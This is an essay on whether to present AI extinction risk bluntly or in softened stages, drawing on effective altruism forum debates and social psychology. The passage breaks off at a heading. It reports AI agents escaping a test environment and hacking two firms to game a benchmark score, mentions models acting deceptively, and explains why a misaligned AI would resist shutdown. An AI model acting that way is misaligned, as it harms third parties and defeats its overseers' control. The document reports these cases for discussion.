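# Blunt and softened ways of presenting AI existential risk, and how they affect who engages

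## The argument that AI could kill everyone, and the people it has to reach

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI x-risk) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. Some AI researchers, company heads and politicians rank it among the most serious dangers the world faces, while others think it remote. People who take the risk seriously disagree about how to present it. Some favour a blunt opening, starting a conversation, talk or campaign with the full claim that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Others favour a staged opening, starting with a milder claim, such as that AI may be hard to control or may cost people their jobs, and making the full claim later. The choice may determine who keeps listening and what they understand the claim to be.

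### The argument in plain steps

The argument is that AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and nobody yet knows how to reliably give such systems the goals their makers intend. If such a system pursued some other goal, it could take control away from people or kill them in the process.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the labs are very near to AI that "can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence. Automated research matters to the argument because an AI that does AI research could help build a better AI, which would do the research faster still, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If it works well, AI might go quickly from matching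 a good engineer to outclassing everybody.

In this argument, a system's goal is whatever outcome its actions steer towards, and the system need not have wishes or feelings. Engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding the behaviour they like over a vast number of attempts, rather than writing its goal in line by line. The system ends up with whatever tendencies earned the reward. Those tendencies may match what the engineers intended, or may match it only in the situations the training covered. The alignment problem is how to make them match reliably.

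Official statements about the alignment problem have become stark. In a letter to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, the director and research director of the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests advanced models, wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model act as its developers intend every time, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. OpenAI had conceded in September that it does not think the industry has solved alignment well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). However, people can agree that alignment is unsolved without accepting that AI could kill everyone. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, also hold that current AI cannot guarantee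 behaviour in line with human intentions, and they conclude that governments and companies should put guardrails on how people use it.

A system with the wrong goal could hurt people mostly because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, gets money and computing power, and keeps people from changing the goal. A weak system that does these things is a nuisance, and somebody turns it off. Trying to turn it off could fail if the system can out-plan everyone who might do so.

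Even people who worry about AI disagree about this argument. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, introduces what Carlsmith considers the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem. Yet *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), also by Carlsmith, disputes a central argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith replies that an AI with thoroughly alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Estimates of the danger also fall well short of certainty. A member of the House of Lords said in January 2026 that the chief executive of Anthropic puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25% (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The full claim is that AI could kill everyone, and a speaker can say so bluntly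 without changing "could" to "will".

### Paperclips and gamed scores

People often explain this argument with two illustrations. The older is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Suppose a factory owner gives an extremely capable AI one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI improves the factory, then acquires more factories and more metal. It prevents anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't make paperclips if it were off. Eventually it turns everything within reach, including whatever people need to stay alive, into paperclips or paperclip machinery.

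The paperclip story shows that an AI could cause a catastrophe without malice if its goal leaves people out and it is capable enough to pursue that goal. The story also sounds ridiculous, so a listener who hears it without any background may well remember the paperclips and forget the reasoning.

The other illustration is specification gaming, in which a system does what somebody asked in a way nobody wanted. This happens in real systems. On 21 July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their sealed environment onto the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had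 felt "viscerally" and said the company had paused its own model training.

The paperclip maximizer is usually described as a case of specification gaming by a system so capable that nobody can intervene. This makes a staged opening attractive, because a speaker can begin with an incident from the news and raise the stakes from there. But such incidents are very different from extinction. After two companies are hacked, the victims can complain and the system's owner can halt the training, but neither is possible once humanity is dead. To get from one to the other, a listener has to accept that systems will become far more capable, that the misbehaviour will persist as they do, and that people will not catch it in time. The inferential gap consists of the steps a listener still lacks between what they already believe and the conclusion they hear. A blunt opening states the conclusion before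 supplying those steps, while a staged opening starts from what the listener already believes and risks running out of time before it reaches the conclusion.

### Who has to hear it, and what for

Whether an opening works depends on what the speaker wants from the listener. "Engage" can mean to keep listening, change a belief, act, or change career, and a listener may do one of these without doing the others.

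Newcomers, often students, are people who might one day work on the problem. In a first conversation, it is enough if they keep listening. The speaker eventually hopes they will change careers, but few people in any audience will. An opening that puts off most of a lecture hall could therefore still succeed if it strongly interests two people who go on to spend their careers on AI safety, while a talk that everyone enjoys and no one follows up on would fail.

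AI researchers already have the technical skills, and some work at the companies developing AI. Speakers want them to change what they study, raise concerns with their employers, or lend their authority to the claim. They are also the audience best placed to notice a sloppy argument, whether it is presented bluntly or gently.

The speaker wants lawmakers to act by holding a hearing, passing a bill or funding a testing body. Lawmakers may not need to believe the full claim to do that. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state-level AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing development, citing in part the threat that rogue models pose to digital infrastructure and essential systems. A legislator can vote on that basis without having any opinion about extinction. But the resulting law may be better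 suited to protecting infrastructure than to preventing extinction.

Voters matter chiefly because lawmakers pay attention to them. Hardly anyone expects the general public to study alignment, and it would be enough for people to change their beliefs about the risk or give AI more weight when they vote. Surveys can measure these changes fairly easily, which is harder to do for the other audiences, but the results can mislead because an opening that changes poll answers might produce no new researchers.

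### How far the claim has moved since 2023

The Overton window is the range of views that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. In the spring of 2023, the claim that AI could kill everyone was near the edge of that range. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers acknowledged that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and said they meant the statement to overcome that obstacle. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

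This was about as blunt as an opening can be, with no lead-up or argument, and it relied on the names attached to it to persuade readers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, went beyond naming the danger. Its open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in all areas, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

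*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from inside the industry, followed in July 2026. An early version of its page listed 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, and by 2 August Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Their statement does not use the word "extinction" or mention people dying. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

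Five weeks later the subject reached the US Congress in much rougher form, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, compares this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Half of the full claim appears in the bill's definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts as superintelligence any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright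 ban in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

On 30 November, the day after the AI Security Institute's letter, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on a core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), describes self-improving AI as a "dangerous tipping point". Burnham also told the committee that the purpose was not "to alarm anybody, or to create a sense that all is doom", according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

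Politicians can now discuss AI risk much more openly, though this is truer of some risks than others. A head of government can raise loss of control in a routine committee session. Extinction also comes up in legislatures, and Parallel Parliament records that the peer who cited Anthropic's chief executive also repeated the 2023 statement. But the most prominent texts of 2026 are mostly about control, and readers have to infer the deaths. Some of this may be softening, meaning any change of words, order, emphasis, severity or subject that a speaker makes so that a message alarms or puzzles people less. Burnham's disclaimer suggests this. But many signatories and officials may simply be saying what they believe, that loss of control is likelier than extinction, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right from the wording alone.

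### The question in dispute

Should a speaker who wants people to engage with x-risk begin with the full claim or a milder one? The question predates the events of 2026, and one of its clearest early treatments came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good. On 25 May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, a user named Ines published a short post titled *EA can sound less weird, if we want it to* on the movement's online forum. The forum's index of posts on *EA messaging* lists it under that date, with 35 comments.

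In the post, Ines argued that people tend to dismiss an idea that sounds absurd, even when the evidence for it is strong. Ideas that resemble science fiction therefore make it harder to attract newcomers, to interest mainstream researchers in the risks of their own work, and to get policymakers to listen. For AI, Ines suggested talking first about failures that are bad but less severe, then adding that matters could get as bad as the paperclip maximizer, because this requires a smaller leap of imagination than starting with the paperclips. Ines recommended the same approach for other dangers. For example, a speaker might describe pandemics as a top priority because they could kill hundreds of millions of people, without mentioning human extinction.

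The post included a warning against the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and then acts as if they had established a bold one. Ines wanted to present the modest claim first to introduce the bold one.

Ines also went further in the post, suggesting that general audiences might never need to consider paperclip maximizers, because the same mechanisms prevent both that extreme case and everyday specification gaming. A speaker who takes that advice never makes the full claim, so the opening is no longer staged. Commenters attacked the technical premise behind the advice, that whatever stops an AI from cheating on a test would also stop one capable of taking over the world.

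## Strange words, strange claims and strange speakers

A listener who finds a talk on AI existential risk weird may be reacting to the speaker's vocabulary, to the claim that AI could kill everyone, or to the speaker. A speaker can replace jargon with everyday words, give reasons that make the startling claim easier to follow, or build a good reputation so that people listen even if they find the speaker odd. The advice to "sound less weird" doesn't distinguish between these remedies, although fixing one kind of strangeness sometimes makes another worse.

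### Jargon can hide the claim

People who worry about AI existential risk have a large private vocabulary. "Alignment" is a mild example, and a worse one is "mesa-optimisation", which is when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. A newcomer who hears several such terms in a row may conclude only that the speaker is talking to somebody else. Plain language can make the message blunter, although it looks like the easiest way to soften it. A critic of Ines's post, who also favoured plain language, pointed this out in the discussion beneath the post.

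The critic had found that ideas often sound less weird with more jargon. A speaker can warn that "a goal-directed AI system may pursue some goal that we don't want", with catastrophic results, or describe the same danger by saying that "an AI system may deliberately kill all the humans". Few newcomers know what "goal-directed" means here, so they assume it refers to something familiar, perhaps the worry that AI copies human prejudices, and agree. They can't misread the sentence about killing that way. The critic also gave an example from outside AI, the view that people should stop lions from killing deer because the deer suffer. Anyone can understand this view, and many people find it bizarre.

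This is one person's experience of talking to people, and neither side in the thread tested it. It probably holds only for jargon that resembles ordinary English. A listener can guess at the meaning of "goal-directed" but will just be confused by "mesa-optimisation". Where it does hold, listeners agree to a different claim from the one the speaker meant, and the speaker may not find out. The phrase "the disempowerment of humanity" in Sanders and Casar's bill could have this effect, since a voter might think it refers to job losses or social media.

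Jargon can fool the speaker as well. Another commenter, who defended Ines's advice, argued that people who repeat technical terms find it hard to notice that they don't understand the argument, because few newcomers can challenge them. If a student organiser has to explain mesa-optimisation in everyday words, everyone in the room can look for flaws in the argument. The same principle favours machine learning terms when the audience is AI researchers, who use those terms every day and can challenge a precise statement more easily than an informal one.

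### The missing steps

The defender agreed that a strange idea can sound stranger in plain words, but disagreed about the cause. The defender argued that "an AI system may deliberately kill all the humans" sounds mad mainly because the listener doesn't know the steps that lead to it. This inferential gap is like a language barrier, except that the listener knows every word and still can't make sense of the sentence. The defender proposed breaking the argument into smaller pieces and starting with one the listener can follow, for example that AI might be hard to control and that some experts therefore think it could be very dangerous.

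The defender compared this to teaching a mathematical proof. A student who follows each line may find the next one obvious, but would be lost if shown only the last. Mathematicians can announce a result without its proof because people trust them to have one. Somebody at a student society's stall doesn't have that trust, so they have to explain their reasoning in the same conversation as the claim. The defender didn't mind if a newcomer left with a tenth of the reasoning and no conclusion, but didn't want them to leave with the conclusion alone.

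To show why, the defender imagined a student at MIT who attends one event, never returns, and years later helps decide strategy at Google DeepMind. If the student remembers only that "an AI might kill us all", they may picture robots from a film and think the people at the event reasoned badly. If the student remembers that AI may be hard to control, a colleague can later build on that, though the argument assumes that someone eventually does.

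The critic agreed that explaining the steps makes the conclusion less weird, but thought that much of the weirdness came from the claim that everyone would die. The critic feared that telling speakers to sound less weird would lead them to pick tame analogies that leave out how the danger works, and to make statements that are true but vague enough to mislead.

If AI risk sounds strange mainly because steps in the argument are missing, a patient explanation should remove most of the strangeness. One encouraging case is *Human Compatible*, a book about AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that it somehow makes the subject not sound weird. He imagined his mother nodding along to it, but also being reassured that a famous professor had written it. Because the book has both the missing steps and a respected author, we can't tell from this case which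 of them made the subject sound less strange.

The critic and the defender eventually agreed to replace "sound less weird" with "be legible", meaning that listeners can follow what the speaker believes and why. The defender conceded that a speaker can avoid sounding weird by saying nothing of substance, and now treated weirdness as a sign that an explanation may be missing, which the critic was happy with.

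A speaker can be legible whether they state the full claim before or after explaining it. Whether to open bluntly depends more on the time available. A listener who hears the full claim at the start of an hour-long seminar will also hear the reasons, but one who hears it in a ten-second clip will not. The critic thought the purpose mattered too. A speaker recruiting technical researchers should choose a legible message even if it reaches fewer people, since people who misunderstand the problem will work on the wrong version of it. A campaigner who wants public support for a particular regulation can do without full legibility, because the public will never give the subject enough attention to follow the whole argument.

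### Weirdness points

Plain words and careful reasoning will not help much if the audience has already dismissed the speaker. In *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely*, Peter Wildeford (2014) described a way to avoid this that was already circulating among effective altruists. On this view, speakers have a small number of weirdness points, and each odd opinion or habit that other people notice uses some up, so a speaker who wants a hearing for one strange idea should limit the others.

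Wildeford gave three psychological reasons for this. The absurdity heuristic is the habit, which Ines also described, of dismissing an idea because it sounds absurd. Social proof is the tendency to believe what many others already believe. The halo effect is the tendency to let one trait colour judgement of the whole person, so that one odd opinion makes the speaker's other opinions look odd. Only the halo effect gives speakers a reason to limit how many odd opinions they voice. The absurdity heuristic and social proof would make it hard to persuade people of AI x-risk even if the speaker were conventional in every other way. But if one odd opinion makes others look odd, keeping quiet about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) might help a speaker talk about AI.

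Wildeford therefore warned that somebody who urges friends to give away half their income, become vegan, sign up for cryonics and support open borders will meet resistance on all of it, and might do better by choosing one. The advice was also to dress conventionally unless clothes are the cause you care about, and to promote an ordinary policy over a radical one if it would do almost as much good. Wildeford even suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that specialises in it, and that 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, might say little about it.

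Wildeford recommended two opposite techniques for ordering what a speaker says. The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a small request and builds up to a large one, much like a staged opening, while the door-in-the-face technique starts with a large request and then offers a smaller one, which is closer to a blunt opening. Both are techniques for making requests, not for stating a belief about extinction, but the pairing shows that a limited budget doesn't by itself favour a gentle start. The budget gives a speaker reason to drop other odd opinions, but it doesn't determine how to present the one that remains.

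Wildeford was sceptical of the evidence from the start and called for market research on how weird people found each idea. In a 2022 comment, Wildeford doubted that the post had done more good than harm and said readers had taken it more seriously than intended. Wildeford thought effective altruism had by then gained enough credibility to withstand some weirdness, and credited that weirdness with putting neglected subjects such as AI risk "on the map".

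### The psychology behind the budget

A reader told Wildeford that social psychologists already had a name for something similar, idiosyncrasy credit. The term comes from Hollander's *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958), which is about why leaders seem to conform to their group's rules more closely than other members yet have the most freedom to change them. Hollander's answer was that the conformity comes first. New members earn credit by meeting the group's expectations and being good at what the group does, and they can later draw on that credit to be different.

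Hollander defined credit as how far a member can depart from what the group expects of everyone before the group punishes them. Competence at the group's main activity raises it, as does any other quality the group values, such as charm or high standing elsewhere. Recent deviations lower it, and the group no longer sees someone as a member once their credit reaches zero. Hollander also supposed that the same deviation lowers a high-status member's credit less than a marginal member's. Each person has separate credit in every group they belong to. Hollander thought that publicly supporting communism in 1958 America would soon exhaust a person's credit with society at large, while growing a beard might exhaust their credit in a student fraternity.

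Hollander's paper proposes a theory. It reports no experiment and did not measure anyone's credit. If credit just means how much deviation a group will tolerate, it is circular to say that a group tolerated someone because they had credit. To test the theory, researchers have to vary competence or earlier conformity and see whether the group's tolerance changes.

Some studies fit this idea. In 1949, before Hollander's paper, Ferenc Merei described placing older children in small groups of younger ones at a Hungarian nursery. The newcomers who became successful leaders went along with the group at first and only later introduced small changes. In 1970, Hollander and a colleague, Julian, reported that elected leaders were more willing than unelected ones to suggest ideas that differed from their group's. But winning an election is only a rough sign that a leader has conformed, and elected leaders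 may just feel more confident.

*Chapter 6*, a textbook chapter on conformity and deviance, covers several other experiments that complicate the picture. In one, Stanley Schachter had actors join discussion clubs that were debating what to do with an offender named Johnny Rocco. Most members wanted counselling for him. An actor who held out for a long jail sentence became unpopular, and members tended to nominate that actor for the dullest committee. Another actor disagreed at first but then came round, and members treated that actor as well as one who had agreed all along. The clubs forgave a strange view only once the actor gave it up, which a speaker on x-risk can't do.

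Serge Moscovici and colleagues found that dissenters can sometimes persuade people without first earning credit with them. They showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were actors who called the slides green. When the actors said "green" every time, the real participants said it in about 8% of their answers. When the actors said it for only 24 of the 36 slides, the figure fell to about 1%. The effect was small, and judging the colour of a slide is very different from judging the risk of human extinction. Still, the result suggests a possible drawback of starting mildly and raising extinction later, because a speaker who does this may look less consistent than one who says the same thing from the start.

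The textbook's most discouraging result for anyone with a minority view comes from Trout, Maass and Kenrick. They gave students an argument for compulsory final exams and presented it as the opinion of either most students or a few. When the exams would start in nine years, the minority version was more persuasive. When they would start in one year, and so affect the students themselves, the minority version made students think harder, but they mostly thought of objections. A speaker who says that AI could soon kill the audience is in much the same position as the minority who wanted exams in one year, unless the audience believes that many others agree.

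In *Rebels with a cause*, van Kleef, Wanders and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why earlier studies had found that breaking rules sometimes reduces people's influence and sometimes increases it. Three of their five studies separated the rules of a small group from those of the larger community around it. In one, they described people at a university graduation whose student society and university expected different clothes. Participants preferred as leaders those who followed their society's rule and broke the university's over those who did the reverse. In another study, people who broke an organisation's rules while following their team's received more leadership tasks when the two sets of rules conflicted, but when they could have followed both, breaking the organisation's rules looked needless.

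On balance, the research supports Hollander's view that credit depends on the group, and gives some support to the idea that conforming first helps. It gives much less support to the idea that each person has a fixed allowance of credit. It also deals mostly with behaviour inside small groups, and a stranger addressing a lecture hall may start with no credit there.

### A budget that can grow

Several of Wildeford's readers objected to the words "a set amount". One proposed that speakers can choose how weird to be, but that fewer people will listen the weirder they are. Others said a speaker can earn more tolerance for strange ideas by dressing well, talking first about a film the listener loves, or turning out to have been right about something unlikely. Wildeford accepted many of these points as refinements and said the advice was for people trying to persuade others, such as ordinary effective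 altruists talking to their friends.

Speakers can also lend each other credibility. One commenter suggested that Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees had made Yudkowsky's arguments more appealing by putting their academic prestige behind them. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement worked the same way, and Hollander's theory explains why this might be effective. Hinton and Bengio had shown the highest competence in the field the warning concerned, so they could say something outlandish about AI without losing much credibility. An undergraduate who used identical words would lose far more. A blunt opening may therefore work for a famous scientist but fail for a student organiser, unless the organiser begins by quoting the scientist.

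Audiences differ as well. A commenter who mixed with both students and Christians could talk about open borders with the students with almost no social penalty, but couldn't mention cryonics to the Christians. Another commenter argued that the people most useful to a radical movement, such as unconventional donors and thinkers, listen more readily to someone who holds unorthodox ideas. Some AI researchers may respond this way, though they might also expect the speaker to know the technical literature.

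"Weird" can also mean that an audience finds a speaker unserious, untrustworthy or unrealistic, as one commenter observed. Wearing a suit may help a speaker seem serious, but it won't persuade a lawmaker who thinks a proposed treaty could never pass. Another commenter worried that people whose appearance or neurodivergence already marks them out may hear that they seem too strange before they even speak, and that merely being visible harms the cause.

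The researcher Katja Grace asked what exactly people dislike when they dislike weirdness, and proposed several models. In one, people object to rarity itself, so whoever first displays an unusual trait pays a price and makes the trait less unusual for everyone after them. In another, weirdness is local, and a person can put up with the cost once, lose the company of those who mind, and then be as odd as they like among those who remain. Weirdness can also be a signal. A torn shirt at a job interview suggests that the applicant doesn't know how to behave, but an applicant who explains that a shrub tore it on the way in removes most of that suspicion. (Grace also considered that a weird trait may be divisive, attracting some people as it repels others.)

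These models lead to different advice about AI x-risk. If rarity is the problem, every blunt speaker makes it easier for the next one, and the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement helped a lot. If weirdness is local, a student group that is blunt from its first meeting may end up comfortable with the full claim but cut off from the rest of the university. The easiest remedy follows from the signal model, and it is to make the full claim while admitting that it sounds like science fiction. Listeners can then see that the speaker knows how the claim comes across, which addresses part of their worry.

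An unusual form can also make a claim seem weirder. In *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, Gwern recommends using a more conventional form as the content becomes more novel. Under this rule, someone with a frightening idea about humanity's future should write it up as drily as possible, while someone explaining settled genetics can use parables. Gwern's main example is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about many of the same ideas, but Yudkowsky, whose style was much more unusual, attracted far more mockery than Bostrom, who wrote in an academic style and had an Oxford affiliation. Gwern also compares how well three of Yudkowsky's stories spread, but admits that three cases are few and that readers may just dislike unpopular theories. If the rule is right, opening with the paperclip maximizer is a problem partly because it presents a strange claim through a strange story, and a speaker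 could warn of extinction without that story.

### If listeners will accept only one strange idea

People usually invoke a limited budget to argue for softening, but Neel Nanda (2022), an AI safety researcher, used similar reasoning in *Post 45* to argue for putting extinction up front. Introductions to effective altruism at the time often began with moral philosophy, especially longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a leading moral priority. Nanda thought this mostly unnecessary because two factual claims were enough to justify working on the biggest dangers: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, and that engineered or natural disease has at least a 0.1% chance.

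Nanda called these "really weird claims" and thought newcomers were right to doubt them. Nanda therefore wanted to keep the argument short, since every extra claim widens the inferential gap and gives the listener another place to drop out. In the discussion that followed, Nanda said that a speaker who can convince someone of only one weird idea should choose the empirical claim about extinction over the moral claim about future people. The pitch Nanda had in mind was fairly blunt and meant to be easy to follow. It was a conversation of ten minutes or more, with reasons and time for questions, and it began with familiar successes, such as the eradication of smallpox, before reaching AI.

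The argument looks strong when one imagines listeners who accept either the risk estimate or longtermism, but not both. Someone who accepts the 1% figure for AI but cares only about people alive today has an excellent reason to want the risk lower, since 1% of eight billion is 80 million. Someone who believes that people born in a thousand years matter as much as anyone now, but regards AI extinction as science fiction, might work on climate change or nuclear war and will probably ignore AI. Nanda, who is sceptical of longtermism and works on AI safety full time, is close to the first case.

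But people who agree that a risk is large can still disagree about what to do. A commenter on Nanda's post supposed that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would cost $100 billion. That is roughly $1,800 per life if we count seven generations of eight billion people each, against about $4,500 for a well-regarded malaria charity. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the price rises to $12,500, so a listener who ignores future people should give to the malaria charity. Another commenter thought the same reduction would cost less than $10 billion, or less than $1,250 per person alive today, which makes it cheaper than the malaria charity even without counting future people. Nobody knows the true cost well. Rejecting the moral claim that future people count therefore changes where the listener should give at the higher estimate, but not at the lower one.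 A third commenter added that the listener also needs to believe that somebody has a workable plan.

The listener who accepts only the moral claim may also be easier to persuade than the example implies. One commenter argued that longtermism gives people a reason to investigate extinction risks, so those who accept it become more willing to consider strange factual claims. The moral case also takes only a few sentences, while Nanda's case for AI risk ran to more than a page, and people who sign up for introductory courses on effective altruism tend to enjoy ethical argument. Nanda replied that people rarely judge a moral claim in isolation and want to know what they would have to do if they accepted it. The two largely agreed in the end on teaching extinction risk first and longtermism afterwards, while making clear that nobody has to accept longtermism to work on extinction risk.

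That order makes especially good sense outside such courses. A lawmaker deciding whether to fund a testing body, or a voter deciding whom to support, can care about a risk to everyone alive today without any theory of what we owe people who don't yet exist.

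## When a gentler presentation keeps the same content, and when it misleads

A speaker who leaves longtermism out of a talk on AI hides nothing important, because the case for preventing extinction can stand without it. But a speaker who came because of extinction risk does hide something important by leaving that out. Both omissions make the talk sound less strange, so how strange a talk sounds is a poor guide to its honesty. A better test is what a reasonable listener who pays attention but knows nothing about the subject would believe afterward. A softened talk can mislead that listener about how dangerous AI is or about what worries the speaker.

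### Five kinds of softening

Speakers can soften a message by changing its words, its order, its emphasis, the severity they state, or its subject.

Softer wording does no harm when it describes the same event. "AI could cause human extinction" is a little more clinical than "AI could kill everyone", but the listener learns the same thing from both. "AI could have catastrophic outcomes" can mislead, because people also use "catastrophic" for a stock market crash or a leak of medical records. A speaker can check what came across by asking the listener to repeat the claim in their own words. The critic in the discussion beneath Ines's post guessed that only about 50 people in the world could make the case for AI risk sound less weird without changing its content, then cut the guess to 30 after asking some people to try. That is one person's strict standard, but it suggests that many speakers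 change the content when they think they are changing only the words.

A staged opening puts the milder dangers first. The speaker might begin with the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment and get to human extinction forty minutes later. People who stay to the end hear all of the content. Someone who leaves halfway has learned something true about hacking, but may think that hacking was the speaker's concern. The speaker can reduce this problem by saying early on that hacking is one of the milder dangers.

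Emphasis is harder to judge because every sentence can be true and nothing need be missing. Suppose a policy adviser worries that terrorists could use AI to design a bioweapon, but worries more that AI could take control from people. If the adviser spends 28 minutes of a half-hour briefing on bioweapons, lawmakers will reasonably assume that bioweapons are the main concern. Other changes of emphasis leave the information intact. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when doctors describe it as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Somebody who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% could likewise speak of a 90% chance of avoiding one. Listeners can work out one figure from the other, but the gentler one may still change their decision.

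Ines suggests saying that pandemics could kill hundreds of millions without mentioning extinction, which changes the stated severity. The AI equivalent is for someone who thinks AI could kill all eight billion people to say "AI could kill millions of people". This is true in the sense that killing everyone includes killing millions, but no listener would take it that way. Webber (2013) explains in *Liar!* that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them and therefore being informative. They conclude that a speaker who meant everyone would have said so. Philosophers call this a conversational implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without stating it. Listeners come away believing in a disaster on the scale of a war, with survivors who can rebuild.

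Switching the subject from extinction to unemployment removes the original content. A listener can accept everything in a talk about AI and unemployment without forming any view about extinction. The talk isn't necessarily misleading, because unemployment is worth discussing for its own sake and a person can worry about both. It misleads if the speaker gives unemployment as the reason they are so worried about AI when the real reason is extinction.

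### The chess robot

The defender of Ines's advice proposed telling newcomers that AI might be hard to control, so some experts think it could be "really dangerous". The critic replied that "really dangerous" could mean many things, including that a chess-playing robot mistakes a child's finger for a piece and breaks it. In the critic's view, the sentence sounds normal largely because it doesn't mention that everyone might die. The speaker has made a different claim instead of making the strange one easier to accept.

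The defender of the softer wording didn't mind if listeners pictured the chess robot. The claim that AI may be hard to control is true of both the broken finger and the end of the world, so these listeners have understood it correctly and can learn about the worse cases later. The defender also argued that both wordings mislead, because a short conversation often can't close the inferential gap and listeners fill it with whatever comes to mind. A blunt opening makes them picture film robots, like the student in the defender's MIT example. If they hear that AI may be hard to control, they think of some everyday accident, but they hold that idea loosely because the words leave so much open. The defender thought people would also remember the robot army longer because it is so odd, and preferred to leave them with a vague belief rather than a vivid false one.

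The gentle wording gets the cause roughly right but understates the scale, while the blunt wording conveys the scale but misidentifies the cause. The defender is probably right that people revise vague beliefs more easily, but someone still has to correct those beliefs. Until then, the listener may support the wrong remedies. Better sensors would protect the child's finger but do nothing about a system that can out-plan everyone. The critic gave a similar example of technology companies keeping a simple backup, such as a feed that shows posts in date order, for when an AI system misbehaves. This would help if the danger is a bad recommendation algorithm, but not much if the danger is extinction. It is hard to call one statement a gentler version of the other when they call for such different responses.

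A speaker could avoid most of this by saying, "AI may be hard to control, and some experts think that losing control of it could kill everyone." That sentence gives both the cause and the scale in about six seconds. It also sounds stranger than the defender's version, which supports the critic's view that much of the strangeness comes from the claim itself. "Some experts think" also softens the sentence, because it lets the speaker report the full claim without admitting to believing it.

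### A script that understates the risk

Most people who talk to newcomers have more than one sentence to work with. A student organiser at the Rochester Institute of Technology wrote about advertising an AI safety discussion by starting from the mistakes that AI systems already make, with human extinction as the extreme case. A commenter replied with a script of three premises:

1. People are giving AI a lot of power and influence.
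2. Large technology companies are spending billions to make AI much more capable.
3. Nobody knows how to ensure that such a complex machine respects human values and doesn't cause great harm.

The commenter admitted that this understates the risk from superintelligence. But when the commenter introduced superintelligence first, laypeople argued about whether AI would ever be smarter than them and became defensive. The commenter therefore wanted them to agree with something before hearing the weirder arguments.

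This script is much better than the chess-robot sentence because the listener learns from its second premise that the danger is growing. But to get from "great harm" to "everyone dies", the listener also needs the premise that AI could become capable enough to stop people from correcting it. The commenter postponed that premise because it is the one people argue about. Somebody who hears only the script will therefore miss both the full claim and the main reason for it, and will have agreed to something that almost nobody disputes.

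The script changes only the order of the points when used as the first two minutes of a longer conversation, but it makes the risk sound less severe if the listener hears nothing else, as the commenter knows. The organiser noticed that the mild version also doesn't explain why effective altruists treat AI as a priority, so a newcomer might reasonably wonder why a club devoted to the world's biggest problems is spending an evening on buggy software.

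### The accusation of lying

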